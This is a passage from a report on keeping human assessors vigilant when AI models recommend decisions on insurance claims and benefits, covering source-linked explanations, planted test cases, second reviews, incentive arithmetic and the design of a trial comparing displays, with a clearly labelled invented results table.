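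### Reasons linked to the file

The retailer's fraud analysts asked for explanations they could easily verify. For the burst-pipe claim, the entry for the missing invoice could link to the email, and the entry for late filing could open the claim form at the date. This addresses errors in the model's inputs and might save time, because the handler no longer has to look for the source.

No one appears to have tested this design on claims or benefit assessors, and the closest evidence comes from other tasks. In a question-answering experiment cited by Warren and colleagues, over-reliance was lower when answers linked to sources. But people seldom opened the links, so Warren and colleagues suggest that the sources' reputation may have mattered more than their contents.

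*AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, gives some reason to prefer highlighting evidence over describing it. Written reasoning made participants significantly more likely to follow a wrong AI suggestion. Highlighting the relevant words in the text did not have this effect, but it did not make participants less likely to follow the wrong suggestion either.

Linking therefore seems worth trying, provided each link opens the exact passage. The screen should also list documents the software could not read or did not search, because links lead only to evidence the software found.

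### Test cases and second reviews

Even with a good screen, assessors may miss the model's errors. An office can check for this by adding closed claims to the ordinary queue, with the names and dates changed. These should be claims that the model got wrong and for which a careful review has established the right answer. The software must intercept each test decision before it triggers a payment or a letter. Staff should know that the queue contains test cases, but not which ones.

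Measuring an office or a display with these cases takes much less time than measuring one handler. A handler who gets two a week will see about 100 in a year. If she catches half, the margin of error on her catch rate will still be about ten percentage points either way.

Test cases contain only the kinds of mistake that the office already knows about. To find others, the office needs a second assessor to decide a random sample of real cases without seeing the score or the first decision. The sample should include cases that the software decided automatically. If a second review of 400 refusals finds that 24 were wrong, the error rate is 6%, give or take about 2.3 points. Where the two assessors disagree, a third should decide, because the second can also be wrong.

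The office can then interpret its override rates. Suppose one handler overrides 50 of 1,000 recommendations and is right on 40 of them, while another overrides 150 and is right on 50. The second handler corrected more of the model's errors but also rejected 100 good recommendations, compared with the first handler's 10. Which handler did better depends on how serious each kind of mistake is, and a target for overrides would be the wrong way to manage either of them.

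Assessors also need time to read each file and freedom to disagree with the model. The office should base daily targets on how long a typical file takes to read, or some files will go unread, as reportedly happened at Cigna. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025) recommends that benefit agencies have dedicated staff with the time and support to analyse and overturn AI decisions. An office can also remove the penalty for disagreeing by asking for a one-line reason whether the assessor accepts or overrides the model, and by keeping agreement with the model out of performance reviews.

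### Why rarer errors make vigilance more expensive

Careful review can become harder to sustain as a model makes fewer mistakes. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon found that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as an AI system becomes more reliable, according to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative.

A simplified version, which is not their own model, shows why. Suppose an insurer cannot see whether a handler checks a claim, only whether a mistake later comes to light. It pays her a bonus *B* for every claim on which none does. Checking takes effort that she values at *c*, and the model is wrong with probability *e*. If she checks, she always gets the bonus. If she doesn't, she still gets it unless the model was wrong. Checking is therefore worth her while only if

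$$B-c\ge(1-e)B,\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad B\ge\frac{c}{e}$$

If the effort of checking a claim is worth 50p to the assessor and the model is wrong on 10% of claims, the bonus for a correct decision has to be at least £5 per claim to make checking worthwhile. If the model is wrong on only 1%, the bonus has to be at least £50, and the insurer pays it on nearly every claim. In practice the bonus would have to be higher still, because many wrongful refusals are never discovered.

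No insurer would pay that. Bastani and Cachon argue that an organisation may rationally delay adopting a better system, let the system decide alone and accept occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. Professional pride makes the problem less severe than it looks from this arithmetic, but according to the Wharton summary, pride is not enough when the system rarely fails.

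Test cases reduce the bonus needed to keep handlers vigilant because they make errors more common. If 5% of the queue consists of test cases on which the model is wrong, and the model is wrong on 1% of the rest, it is wrong on just under 6% of all files. The required bonus then falls from £50 to about £8.40, but handlers spend time on claims that aren't real.

The Wharton summary also recommends systems that are predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others. If a model often misreads handwritten invoices but almost never misreads typed ones, handlers can focus on checking the handwritten ones, where errors are common enough to justify the effort.

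### An evaluation an agency could run

Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban point out that existing research does not settle which forms of oversight work in benefit agencies. An agency can run its own test on closed cases, so that nobody's payment depends on the result. A panel first establishes the right answers from the files, without seeing the model's output. Assessors then decide the cases with one of four displays:

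- the file only;
- the file, score and recommendation;
- the same with an explanation;
- the same with a placebo explanation, which looks similar but lists irrelevant details.

Each case goes to four assessors, each using a different display. Every assessor uses all four displays, in random order. This design avoids the fixed order of the retailer experiment and spreads hard cases and weak assessors across the displays. But assessors can carry what they learn about the model from one display to another. The agency could prevent this by giving each assessor a single display, but it would then need many more assessors.

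The number of cases depends mainly on how often the model is wrong. Suppose assessors catch 40% of its errors with the score alone, and the agency wants to know whether an explanation raises this to 50%. For the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real change of that size, the number of errors needed for each display is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.4\times0.6+0.5\times0.5)}{(0.5-0.4)^2}\approx385$$

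The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the chance of detection. The second bracket in the numerator measures how much the results vary by chance.

If the model is wrong in 10% of cases, each display needs 3,850 cases to produce 385 errors. With 4,000 cases for each of four displays, assessors make 16,000 decisions. At five minutes each, that is about 1,330 hours, or one week's work for 38 people. The retailer experiment had about 75 frauds in each condition, so by the same formula it could not have reliably detected a change smaller than about 23 percentage points.

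The agency could halve the work by choosing cases so that the model is wrong on 20% of them. But the retailer's first experiment suggests that an unusual mix of cases can change how people decide, so this smaller trial would be less realistic. Dropping the file-only and placebo displays would also halve the work, but the agency would not learn whether the score helps or whether the content of the explanation matters.

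The next table gives invented results for an agency that awards emergency rent grants. For simplicity, the model recommended refusal in all 4,000 cases and was wrong in 400. The agency counts a wrongful refusal as 12 times as harmful as a wrongful payment, because the applicant may be evicted. The last column gives the total harm, measured in wrongful payments. The table has two rows for the explanation, showing two ways the trial could turn out.

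| Display | Errors caught (of 400) | Good advice followed (of 3,600) | Right decisions | Average time | Felt sure | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File only | 200 | 2,880 | 3,080 | 6.0 min | 30% | 3,120 |
| Score | 160 | 3,240 | 3,400 | 5.0 min | 40% | 3,240 |
| Score and placebo | 160 | 3,240 | 3,400 | 5.2 min | 40% | 3,240 |
| Score and explanation, if it exposes errors | 200 | 3,240 | 3,440 | 5.5 min | 45% | 2,760 |
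| Score and explanation, if it only persuades | 140 | 3,420 | 3,560 | 5.0 min | 60% | 3,300 |

With the persuasive explanation, assessors make the most correct decisions, decide fastest and are most confident. It also does the most harm, because 20 more people lose a grant they were entitled to than with the score alone. The explanation that exposes errors adds only 40 correct decisions, all for people who would otherwise have been wrongly refused.

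In the file-only row, assessors working without the model make 320 fewer right decisions than they do with the score, but they do slightly less harm. If the agency counted both kinds of mistake equally, the score would clearly be worth having. The agency should therefore decide how much weight to give each kind of mistake before it sees the results, preferably with advice from people who receive the grants.

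The placebo shows whether the reasons themselves matter. If assessors also caught 200 errors with the placebo, the improvement would probably come from having extra text to read, which slowed them down, and a short pause might work as well. The agency should also separately check how confident assessors were when they missed an error, since a rise in confidence is useful only if it comes mainly on correct decisions.

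A trial of a few weeks cannot show whether assessors will still be checking recommendations a year later, after seeing thousands that were mostly correct. If the agency adopts the explanation, it can keep putting test cases in the live queue and track whether the share of errors assessors catch stays near 50%.
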